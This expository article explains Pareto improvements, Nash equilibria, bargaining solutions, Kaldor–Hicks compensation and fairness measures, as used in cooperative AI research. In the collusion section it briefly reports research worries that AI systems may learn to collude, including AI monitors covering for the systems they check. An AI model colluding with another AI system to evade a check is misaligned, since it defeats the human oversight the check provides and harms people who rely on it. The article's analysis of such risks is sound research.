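# Pareto Improvement and Distributive Fairness as Criteria for Cooperation among Agents

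## Games, payoffs and Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and no agent worse off. The idea comes from the Italian economist and sociologist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), and it is now the most widely shared test of whether agents with different goals have cooperated well. If two states sign a treaty instead of fighting a war, or two litigants save legal fees by settling out of court, both sides can be better off. The test does not determine how they should divide the gain. A plaintiff and a defendant may both be better off settling for either 40,000 or 60,000 dollars than going to trial, but the plaintiff wants the larger sum and the defendant the smaller.

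Theorists disagree about how much that omission matters. Some accept any Pareto improvement as a good outcome. Others want a rule that picks one division (a bargaining solution) or a formula that combines everyone's payoffs into one score (a welfare function). Still others look for improvements that agents could accept without agreeing on a division. They all use the same few terms, most of them from game theory.

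### Agents, actions and payoffs

A game is a situation in which each agent's payoff depends on what all the agents do. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a game by a set of players and, for each player $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a payoff function $u_i$ that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. The players can be people, firms, states or computer programs, and a program usually acts for someone else, called its principal. A player's strategy can be a single action (a pure strategy) or a random choice among actions with set probabilities (a mixed strategy).

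The payoffs are utilities, which are numbers that represent the agent's preferences, whatever they are. If a player cares about the other player's welfare, the payoffs already include that concern. Utility also differs from money. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that most people would keep a sure 999,999 dollars rather than gamble it on an even chance of two million. If the same figures were utilities, the agent would by definition take the gamble, because its expected utility is one million.

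Where do the numbers come from? Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, explains a method that John von Neumann published with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Take two rewards, $a$ and $b$, of which the agent prefers $b$, and set $u(a)=0$ and $u(b)=1$. For any reward $c$ that she ranks between them, look for the lottery over $a$ and $b$ that she finds exactly as good as $c$. If that lottery gives her $b$ with probability 1/5 and $a$ otherwise, then $u(c)=1/5$. (The method needs orderly preferences. It breaks down, for instance, if they run in a circle.)

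The 0 and the 1 at the start were arbitrary, so a utility scale has no natural zero or unit. The same is true of everyday temperature scales. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so whether one temperature is "twice as warm" as another depends on the scale. Similarly, if $u$ represents an agent's preferences, then so does $u' = \alpha u + \beta$ for any constants $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta$.

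When the payoffs of different agents are added up, the ranking of outcomes can therefore depend on how each agent's utilities are scaled. Suppose that two players can have either (4, 1) or (2, 2), with player 1's payoff first. The totals are 5 and 4, so (4, 1) ranks higher. Multiplying player 2's utilities by three changes nothing about what player 2 wants, but the pairs become (4, 3) and (2, 6), the totals become 7 and 8, and the ranking reverses. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Pareto Optimality*, liken this problem to maximising revenue without knowing which currency each figure is in. Adding the payoffs requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one agent's gain is larger or smaller than another's, which the agents' preferences alone do not provide.

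### Improvement, efficiency and the frontier

A Pareto comparison gets by without that judgement. Outcome $y$ is a Pareto improvement on outcome $x$ if

$$u_i(y) \ge u_i(x) \text{ for every agent } i, \quad \text{and} \quad u_j(y) > u_j(x) \text{ for at least one agent } j.$$

Each inequality compares two payoffs of the same agent, so rescaling anyone's utilities doesn't change the result. This definition is the weak form, since some agents may gain nothing. A strict Pareto improvement requires that everyone gain, so $u_i(y) > u_i(x)$ for every $i$. Going from (1, 1) to (3, 3) is a strict improvement. Going from (1, 1) to (3, 1) is only a weak one, and player 2 has no reason of her own to help bring it about.

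An outcome $x$ is Pareto-efficient, or simply efficient, if no feasible $y$ is a Pareto improvement on it. (Many authors write "Pareto-optimal" for the same thing.) The Pareto frontier is the set of all efficient payoff combinations:

$$F = \{(u_1(x), \dots, u_n(x)) : x \text{ is feasible and efficient}\}.$$

On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the Pareto frontier is the upper-right edge of the payoffs the players can achieve. Moving from one point on the frontier to another always lowers someone's payoff.

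Calling a distribution Pareto efficient is weaker praise than it sounds. The CORE Econ textbook unit *Evaluating outcomes* gives the example of food going to people who are already full while others starve. This distribution is efficient as long as the well-fed enjoy every bite even a little, because feeding the hungry would make the well-fed worse off.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two small games are enough to show most of what can go wrong between agents who could both gain. The prisoner's dilemma is the older of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment with its payoff structure in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

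| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and the payoffs are (1, 1).

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Write $s_i^*$ for agent $i$'s strategy and $s_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's. The condition is

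$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*) \text{ for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative strategy } s_i.$$

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the game, but it is inefficient because (3, 3) is a strict Pareto improvement on it. The other three outcomes are all efficient, including (5, 0) and (0, 5), where one player gets nothing. An efficient outcome is not always a Pareto improvement on an inefficient one. For example, (5, 0) is not a Pareto improvement on (1, 1), because the column player's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

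Mutual cooperation stays efficient here even if the players can toss a shared coin to choose between (5, 0) and (0, 5), because the coin toss gives each of them only 2.5 on average. If the lone defector's payoff were 7, the coin toss would give each player 3.5 on average, which is more than mutual cooperation gives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the condition for mutual cooperation to stay efficient in the symmetric game as $R \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(T+S)$, where $R$ is the payoff from mutual cooperation, $T$ that of a lone defector and $S$ that of a lone cooperator.

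### Bach or Stravinsky

In the other game nobody is tempted to betray anybody. Two friends want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, and either concert in company is better than an evening apart. Textbooks usually make the payoffs mirror images of each other. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use an asymmetric version:

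| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

(B, B) and (S, S) are the game's two equilibria in pure strategies, since a player who switches alone drops to 0. Both are also efficient. Moving from (4, 1) to (2, 2) lowers player 1's payoff by two, and moving back lowers player 2's by one, so the Pareto criterion does not rank the two equilibria.

The game has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, which is worse for both players than either pure equilibrium. Player 1 chooses B with probability 2/3 and player 2 chooses B with probability 1/3, which leaves each indifferent between the two actions. They choose the same action with probability only 4/9, and the expected payoffs are 4/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2.

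The disagreement point, $d = (d_1, d_2)$, is the pair of payoffs the agents get if they reach no agreement. In this game, $d = (0, 0)$ is a natural choice. An agreement with payoffs $(x_1, x_2)$ gives agent $i$ a surplus of $x_i - d_i$, its gain over the disagreement point. At (B, B) the agents gain 4 and 1, and at (S, S) they gain 2 each. Adding these gains into a "total surplus" again requires a common unit. Money can serve as that unit if each agent's utility rises roughly in proportion to it.

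### Coordination, social dilemmas and bargaining

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes a bargaining situation as one in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit "in more than one way". *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) defines it formally as a set of feasible payoff pairs and a disagreement point in that set, where at least one feasible pair is better than the disagreement point for both players. The set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, because the players can always agree to a lottery between two agreements. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, using a shared fair coin to choose between (4, 1) and (2, 2) gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5).

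A bargaining problem is a situation in which several efficient outcomes are better for every agent than failing to agree, but the agents rank those outcomes differently. Two similar kinds of game are easy to confuse with it.

In a pure coordination game, the agents have identical interests and only need to match their choices. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. The drivers pass safely if both choose the left or both choose the right, and crash otherwise. Both safe outcomes are efficient, and neither driver minds which one comes about. In a social dilemma, by contrast, each agent gains by defecting, even though all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

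| Game | Equilibria in pure strategies | Do the players prefer different ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving (pure coordination) | Two, both efficient | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma (social dilemma) | One, inefficient | There is only one |
| Bach or Stravinsky (bargaining problem) | Two, both efficient | Yes |

A game can be both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem. Stastny and colleagues built a grid game in which two agents can pick up some coins only by stepping on them together, and these joint coins benefit one agent more than the other. Each agent can also pick up certain coins alone. The game is a social dilemma because the agents are tempted to take coins alone, and a bargaining problem because they can disagree about how often the less favoured agent should be allowed to do so.

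Even the prisoner's dilemma becomes a bargaining problem once the players can make binding agreements that include lotteries. An even chance of (3, 3) or (5, 0) has an expected payoff of (4, 1.5). Both players prefer this to (1, 1), and the row player also prefers it to (3, 3). This is rarely a problem in practice, because the game is symmetric and (3, 3) is the obvious agreement. Similarly, in the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the players can use a fair public coin to choose the outcome, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. The asymmetric version, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), has no such obvious answer. Several rules exist for choosing between the two outcomes, and they do not all give the same result.

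### Agents that learn

Much of the recent evidence comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error how to act in an environment that they share. At each time step $t$ an agent observes something, chooses an action and receives a reward $r_i^t$. Its policy $\pi_i$ takes the place of a strategy: it is a rule that turns everything the agent has observed so far into probabilities over actions. The payoff is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

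$$V_i(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_i^t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The definitions of equilibrium and efficiency carry over, with $V_i$ in place of $u_i$ and policies in place of strategies.

Repetition can change which outcomes are stable. Suppose that two agents play the prisoner's dilemma forever with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$, and that each cooperates until the other defects, then defects from then on. Continued cooperation is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$ to each agent. An agent that defects now gets 5 immediately and then 1 per round, which is worth 14, so it does better to keep cooperating. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and with these payoffs it remains one for any $\gamma$ of at least 0.5. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the agents might not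 learn to cooperate.

Researchers test such agents in self-play, where an agent plays with the partner it trained with, and in cross-play, where its partner comes from a separate training run. *ConventionPlay* (2026) arranges the results in a cross-play matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the return when policy $i$ plays with policy $j$. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) averages the off-diagonal entries to get a cross-play score.

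Agents can score much worse with partners from other training runs than with their own training partners. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn in self-play to swerve left or to swerve right. Each robot avoids its training partner every time, but robots from separate runs crash in half of their encounters. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a stricter setting, zero-shot coordination, in which the parties may agree in advance on a learning rule but not on the random seeds for training, and must then cooperate without having practiced together. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), however, driving agents from five separate training runs did about as well with one another as with their own training partners.

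Those examples are coordination problems, where any shared convention would satisfy everyone. In Bach or Stravinsky, one training run may settle on (B, B) and another on (S, S). Both outcomes are efficient in self-play, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). But if player 1 from one run is paired with player 2 from the other and neither adapts, they get (0, 0) every time. Here the two principals would also disagree about which convention to adopt to fix this.

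## Pareto improvement as the test of cooperation

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two friends can agree that going to either concert together is better than spending the evening apart, without settling which concert is fairer. Many researchers likewise set fairness aside when they judge cooperation, and say that agents have cooperated well once they have found every change that helps some of them and hurts none.

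### The case for the criterion

The Pareto criterion requires very little information. Suppose a logging company and a conservation charity are negotiating over which parts of a forest to fell. A mediator can ask each of them to rank two proposed maps and see whether both prefer the same one. She doesn't have to decide how many old trees are worth one job, because she never compares the company's gain with the charity's. CORE Econ calls the criterion cautious because its only value judgement is the least controversial one available.

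A second argument appeals to consent. A strict Pareto improvement gives everyone affected a reason to agree to it, so no one needs to use force. This matters in practice because there is no world government, and a state that would lose from a treaty can refuse to sign. The argument is weaker for changes that leave some agents no better or worse off. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025), a paper on coordination among drones, points out that an agent may have to change its action purely for another's benefit. A small payment from the agent who gains could turn such a change into a strict improvement.

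Rival theories of welfare also agree on strict improvements. A move from (1, 1) to (3, 2) raises the sum of the payoffs from 2 to 5, their product from 1 to 6, and the worse-off agent's payoff from 1 to 2. Someone who ranks outcomes by any of these three numbers will favour the move. (Someone who considers only the worse-off agent's payoff would be indifferent to a move to (3, 1).) The exception is someone who cares only about equality, who would have to prefer (1, 1) even though both agents are worse off there. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection to equality, and most philosophers who value equality respond by valuing other things as well.

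In some games, the Pareto criterion is enough to identify what is best for every agent. CORE Econ describes two farmers who choose between growing rice and growing cassava. If each grows the crop that suits his land, both get a payoff of 6, and both prefer this to every other outcome. Agents also agree on what is best when their payoffs are identical, as those of a robot team might be. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the outcomes with the highest shared reward are then the efficient ones and the ones that maximize welfare, and the remaining difficulty is to get separate agents to choose the same optimum.

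### Definitions of cooperation in AI research

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, and how they can help people cooperate. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out the field's agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They describe problems of cooperation as those in which agents "seek ways to jointly improve their welfare", and argue that such problems are nearly everywhere. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two actions each, if games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes. In the overwhelming majority of these games, the players have at least some interest in common.

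Dafoe and colleagues ask, for example, whether a navigation app could give drivers a combination of routes that is a Pareto improvement over the traffic that results when they choose separately. They also want a cooperative individual to look for changes that would bring the whole group to the Pareto frontier. They consider the task of improving joint welfare "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for a given set of agents. That description fits the rice and cassava farmers but fits Bach or Stravinsky less well, because either concert improves joint welfare and the friends still have to pick one.

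*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a situation where the agents' interests partly overlap and partly clash. This covers wars and lawsuits, and also the overuse of a fishery by people who bear each other no ill will. Oddly, it doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma outcome (5, 0), where one player exploits the other completely, because that outcome is Pareto efficient.

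*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) also requires stability. It defines successful cooperation as reaching a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, which is an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this definition oddly counts mutual defection as successful cooperation, because it is the only equilibrium, and excludes mutual cooperation, which isn't an equilibrium. The definition makes more sense in repeated games, where mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium.

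*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) builds a measure for AI assistants on the same concept. It takes the Pareto-optimal equilibrium $\sigma^*$ that is worst for the assistant's partner and adds up how far the partner falls short of it over $T$ rounds:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_{\text{partner}}(\sigma^*) - u_{\text{partner}}(a_t) \right],$$

where $a_t$ is the pair of actions in round $t$. The paper calls $R$ the assistant's altruistic regret, and lower is better. Suppose that the partner is player 2 in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). The worst efficient equilibrium for her gives her 1. Ten rounds of failed coordination therefore produce a regret of 10, and ten rounds of Bach produce a regret of 0. An assistant can get a perfect score while its partner never once hears Stravinsky.

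All of these definitions are based on outcomes. Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026), in *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, instead assess conduct by comparing what an agent brought about with what a self-interested agent would have brought about in its place. A driver who keeps to her lane because it is the fastest way home may help everyone behind her, but she earns no credit on this kind of measure because a selfish driver would have done the same. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) classifies actions by their payoffs. One action counts as cooperating and another as defecting only if both players do better when both cooperate than when both defect, and if cooperating benefits the other player.

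According to Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, the benchmark *CoopEval* (2026) scores language-model agents on a scale where 0 is the outcome in which everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome. This scale makes games with different payoffs comparable, but an average score can hide who gained. In the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs of (5, 0) would give the exploiter a score of 2 and the victim −0.5, for an average of 0.75. Tewolde writes that evaluations also need to examine who benefits and who bears the costs.

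One remedy is to report the division separately. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), a study of learning agents that harvest apples, gives the total reward and also a measure of equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. For $n$ agents with total rewards $u_1, \dots, u_n$ it is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |u_i - u_j|}{2n \sum_i u_i}.$$

Here is how these standards classify three outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma when the players meet once:

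| Standard | Both cooperate (3, 3) | One exploits the other (5, 0) | Both defect (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, as Hammond and colleagues define it | No | No | Yes |
| Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium | No | No | Yes |
| Average on a scale from 0 (all defect) to 1 (all cooperate) | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Equality, $E$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Equality is perfect when both players defect, so it is a poor measure on its own. A reader needs both efficiency and equality to tell the three outcomes apart.

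There is still no agreed definition. *Cooperative AI*, an introductory essay by a staff member of the Cooperative AI Foundation, collects six different descriptions of the field. The essay favors defining cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, which requires more than efficiency. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the foundation's online course, asks students to write a formal definition and warns them that researchers are still working on one.

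The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues against relying on standard games. The prisoner's dilemma is probably in language models' training data, and a model may cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its goals. The paper proposes testing separate properties of an agent instead, including whether it actively searches for Pareto improvements. The list also includes altruism, spite and skill at coercion, since an agent that is good at finding mutual gains could still be dangerous to deal with.

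### How little the criterion ranks

The four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma form six pairs, and the Pareto criterion ranks only one of them, placing (3, 3) above (1, 1). Most people would also call mutual cooperation better than exploitation, but they need some other principle to justify that judgment.

The problem grows with the number of agents. Suppose that each of $n$ agents is equally likely to prefer either of two outcomes, independently of the others. The probability that they all prefer the same one is

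$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}.$$

If each agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others, the chance that they all prefer the same one is one half for two agents, 1 in 512 for ten, and practically zero for a city. Real preferences aren't independent, and everybody in a city may want clean water. But almost any new road or tax makes at least one person worse off, and then the Pareto criterion can't be used to rank it against the status quo.

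### Threats and the choice of baseline

Whether an outcome is a Pareto improvement depends on the baseline. In a negotiation, the baseline is usually the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the agents fail to agree. An agent can sometimes change this baseline by making a threat.

Suppose two firms can earn 10 by working together and 3 each by working alone. The disagreement point is (3, 3), so firm 2 would turn down any deal that gives it less than 3. Now firm 1 commits to sabotaging firm 2 if the talks fail. The sabotage would cost firm 1 one unit and leave firm 2 with nothing, so the new disagreement point is (2, 0).

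| Deal | Gains compared with (3, 3) | Gains compared with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | +2, +2 | +3, +5 |
| (8, 2) | +5, −1 | +6, +2 |

Before the threat, (8, 2) was not a Pareto improvement, because firm 2 did better alone. After the threat it is a strict one. Firm 2 now has good reason to sign, and it ends up with less than it would have had if the firms had never met. The deal is also efficient, as is every other way of dividing the 10. (Bargaining solutions take the disagreement point as an input, so threats can affect them too.)

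Threats also weaken the argument from consent. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger prefers that to being shot, and so does the mugger, but few people would call this successful cooperation. It seems natural to set the baseline at what would have happened without the threat, but this requires a way to tell threats from ordinary bargaining. A union that threatens to strike also lowers its employer's payoff from disagreement, and so does a customer who threatens to shop elsewhere. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1969 that a threat makes its target worse off than in the normal or morally expected course of events. If he is right, the baseline depends on a view about what people may do to one another, which the Pareto criterion does not supply.

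This is also a problem for the definition of conflict as inefficiency. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as examples of conflict, but if firm 2 gives in to the threat, the outcome is (8, 2), which is on the frontier. By their definition, there is conflict only if firm 2 refuses and firm 1 carries out the threat.

The skills that agents need to cooperate also make it easier for them to threaten each other. Dafoe and colleagues point out that an agent that understands its partner also understands the partner's weaknesses, and that an agent able to make credible promises can also make credible threats. Clifton and Martin (2022), in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, conclude that the field should concentrate on skills that reliably raise social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously dual-use. Dafoe and colleagues tentatively suggest favoring commitments that need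 several parties, such as contracts, over commitments that one party can make alone. The two firms illustrate why this might work. Firm 1 can commit to sabotage alone, but a contract needs firm 2's signature, and firm 2 will not sign for less than 3 unless somebody has already threatened it.

### Collusion and harm to outsiders

A Pareto improvement must leave no agent worse off, but the definition does not specify which agents count. When two parties gain at the expense of a third, the change can be a Pareto improvement only if the third party is not counted.

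Suppose two sellers can each make a product for 4 dollars a unit. Ten buyers would pay up to 10 dollars for one unit, and ten others would pay up to 6. If the sellers compete on price, they drive it down to 4 dollars and make no profit. If they agree to charge 10, only the first ten buy, and the sellers share a profit of 60 dollars.

| | Price of 4 (competition) | Price of 10 (collusion) | Change |
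|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | 0 | 30 | +30 |
| Seller 2 | 0 | 30 | +30 |
| All buyers | 80 | 0 | −80 |
| Total | 80 | 60 | −20 |

For the sellers alone, collusion is a strict Pareto improvement. They face a social dilemma because each could undercut the other and take the whole market, and collusion resolves it. An experimenter who recorded only the sellers' payoffs would conclude that they were cooperating very well. When the buyers are counted too, collusion is no longer a Pareto improvement. It is also inefficient, because ten people who would pay more than the product costs to make go without it.

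Dafoe and colleagues discuss such cases under the heading of exclusion and collusion. Their examples include bidders who rig an auction and students who share answers in an exam. They also cite arguments from law and economics that pricing algorithms may make collusion more likely, even without explicit communication between firms. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems can learn to collude because it is advantageous, even when their developers never intended it. They also worry about safety methods in which one AI system checks another. If the two systems do better by covering for each other, the person who relies on the check is the outsider.

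*Interactions across multiple games* (2025) models a group whose members meet in two kinds of game. Cooperation in the good game has a social value $V_G > 0$ and cooperation in the bad game has a social value $V_B < 0$. If the games occur with probabilities $p_G$ and $p_B$, a group that always cooperates produces

$$p_G V_G + p_B V_B.$$

Suppose two officials spend half their time on useful projects, which are worth 4 to the public when they cooperate, and half on opportunities for fraud, which are worth $-6$ when they cooperate. Full cooperation is worth $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 6 = -1$, so the public would be better off if the two never cooperated. It would be best off if they cooperated only on the useful projects.

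Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless think that large and widely shared increases in the ability to cooperate tend to be good overall. They argue that cooperation benefits the cooperators directly and harms outsiders only indirectly, while gains in coercive skill largely cancel out when everyone makes them, as when two chess players both train. They also point to history, where larger, more inclusive groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones. The example of the sellers shows why it matters that the increases are widely shared, since the indirect harm of 80 exceeds the direct gain of 60. If the buyers could organise as easily as the sellers, they might jointly bargain the price back down, but twenty strangers usually find this harder than two firms do.

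### Kaldor–Hicks compensation

Now suppose a regulator wants to break up the sellers' agreement. The buyers would gain 80 dollars and the sellers would lose 60, so ending the collusion isn't a Pareto improvement either. If only Pareto improvements are acceptable, anyone who benefits from the current arrangement can veto changes that would make them worse off.

Economists faced this problem in the 1930s, when they argued about whether they could recommend any real policy without interpersonal comparisons. Nicholas Kaldor proposed a solution in 1939, and John Hicks developed it the same year. Under the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain, which helped consumers and hurt landlords. In the case of the two sellers, the buyers could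 pay them 70 dollars to compete, and each side would be 10 dollars better off. Breaking up the agreement therefore passes the test, even if the buyers pay nothing.

The extension ranks many more pairs of outcomes than the original criterion. If the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are dollars that the players can give each other, a move from (1, 1) to (5, 0) passes the test, because the row player could pay the column player 2 dollars, leaving them with (3, 2). When money can be transferred freely, the test amounts to comparing totals. Mutual cooperation comes first with 6, the two cases of exploitation tie with 5, and mutual defection comes last with 2.

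But the row player doesn't have to pay. Suppose that a factory can earn an extra 100,000 dollars a year by discharging waste into a river, and that the waste would cost the fishing families downstream 60,000. If the factory gave them 75,000, it would gain 25,000 and they would gain 15,000. If it kept the money, it would gain 100,000 and they would lose 60,000. The change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test either way, because the test requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that if the winners do pay, the change is an ordinary Pareto improvement and the new test is redundant. If they don't, he argued, the test gives the losers no reason to accept their loss.

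Kaldor answered that whether to compensate the losers is a political question, which economists have no special authority to settle. Hicks argued in 1941 that if a society consistently chose policies by this test, almost everyone would probably come out ahead in the long run, because people who lost from one policy would gain from another. This is plausible when losses fall more or less at random, but much less so when the test measures them in money. Poor people can pay little to avoid a harm, so a planner who looks for the cheapest place to put waste will keep choosing places where poor people live.

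The test also has a logical problem. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass. Suppose that Ann has two apples and Bob has one orange, and that both would rather have one fruit of each kind than two of the same kind. A change would leave Ann with one apple and Bob with two oranges. It passes because Bob could then give Ann an orange, leaving her better off than at the start and him no worse off. The reversal also passes, because after it Ann could give Bob an apple. She would then have one apple, as she had before the reversal, and he would have an apple and an orange, which he prefers to two oranges. Scitovsky proposed requiring that a change pass and its reversal fail, which avoids this contradiction but leaves more pairs of outcomes unranked.

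### Sen's objection and the minimum-condition reply

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen also made the most familiar objection to Pareto efficiency itself, which is that an efficient economy can leave some people close to starvation, as in CORE Econ's food example. He added that letting Rome burn was efficient if stopping the fire would have spoiled the emperor Nero's enjoyment.

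Pareto improvements can also create inequality where there was none. If two players start at (1, 1) and only player 1's payoff rises, to (2, 1), then (3, 1), and eventually (100, 1), every step is a Pareto improvement. If player 2 minds being left behind, her utility should fall, and the later steps should not count as Pareto improvements. But many people would object to the result on her behalf even if she didn't mind.

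Defenders of the criterion accept all of this and reply that they offered it only as a minimum condition, not as a full account of justice. An efficient outcome may still be terrible, but at an inefficient one somebody could be made better off without making anyone else worse off. CORE Econ takes this position when it recommends assessing fairness alongside efficiency. Pareto himself did not think that only efficiency mattered. He urged economists to study conflicts over how to divide goods, and wrote that people spend their efforts partly on producing things and partly on appropriating what others have produced.

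The reply successfully answers the charge that the criterion endorses starvation. But Sen's second argument, also from 1970, challenges even the minimum condition. A prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each may decide about his own reading, then nobody reading is better than the prude reading, and the libertine reading is better than nobody reading. But both men prefer the prude reading to the libertine reading. These three judgements form a cycle, so respect for personal liberty and the Pareto criterion cannot both hold in every case. One common response is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives, which protects the criterion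 by restricting the preferences it applies to.

The minimum condition also helps less when agents apply it one step at a time. Suppose that two players of the prisoner's dilemma move from (1, 1) to the lottery worth (4, 1.5) as their standing arrangement and agree to discuss fairness later. When they do, moving to (3, 3) would lower the row player's payoff by 1 per round, so he can refuse because the move is not a Pareto improvement.

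## Dividing the gains by a bargaining solution

The column player in that example made the mistake of accepting the lottery before the two players had settled how to divide the gains. They could have first agreed on a rule for doing so, such as a bargaining solution. A bargaining solution is a function that takes the set $S$ of feasible payoff pairs and the disagreement point $d$ and returns one pair from $S$.

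The usual way to choose a rule is to list a few general properties that a fair rule should have, called axioms, and work out which rules have all of them. People may agree on axioms even when they disagree about the division. For example, two business partners who each think they deserve the larger share might still agree that swapping their names should not change the answer. Sometimes a short list of axioms leaves only one rule.

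Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes two uses for a bargaining solution. One is to predict what rational negotiators will agree on, and the other is to recommend a compromise, as an arbitrator would. An axiom may be plausible for one purpose but not the other, and this matters most when asking what agents with weak fallbacks should get.

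### Three solutions and the sum

The three best-known solutions all look at each agent's gain over the disagreement point, $x_i - d_i$. The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains:

$$\max_{x \in S,\; x \ge d} \; (x_1 - d_1)(x_2 - d_2).$$

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also uses each agent's aspiration payoff $a_i$, which is the most that agent $i$ could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than at $d$. It is the highest feasible point at which both agents get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

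$$\frac{x_1 - d_1}{a_1 - d_1} = \frac{x_2 - d_2}{a_2 - d_2}.$$

The egalitarian solution is the highest feasible point at which the gains are equal, so $x_1 - d_1 = x_2 - d_2$.

The asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), shows how the bargaining solutions work. Suppose the friends toss a shared coin that selects Bach with probability $p$. Their expected payoffs are then $(2 + 2p,\; 2 - p)$. If they don't agree, each gets 0. The table also includes the rule of maximising the sum of the payoffs, for comparison.

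| Rule | Calculation | $p$ | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $4 + p$ is largest at $p = 1$ | 1 | (4, 1) |
| Nash | $(2+2p)(2-p) = 4 + 2p - 2p^2$ is largest at $p = 1/2$ | 1/2 | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $(2+2p)/4 = (2-p)/2$ | 1/2 | (3, 1.5) |
| Egalitarian | $2 + 2p = 2 - p$ | 0 | (2, 2) |

The friends go to Bach if they maximize the sum of their payoffs, and to Stravinsky if they follow the egalitarian rule. Under the other two rules they toss a fair coin, which gives each friend, on average, three quarters of the payoff from his or her favourite concert.

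Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agree here only because of the particular numbers. For a case in which all four rules differ, take two companies that can carry out one of three joint projects, with payoffs of (0, 20), (30, 16) and (50, 0). They can also use a lottery to choose between projects, and they get (0, 0) if they fail to agree. The Pareto frontier then has two straight pieces:

$$x_2 = 20 - \tfrac{2}{15}x_1 \;\text{ for } 0 \le x_1 \le 30, \qquad x_2 = 40 - \tfrac{4}{5}x_1 \;\text{ for } 30 \le x_1 \le 50.$$

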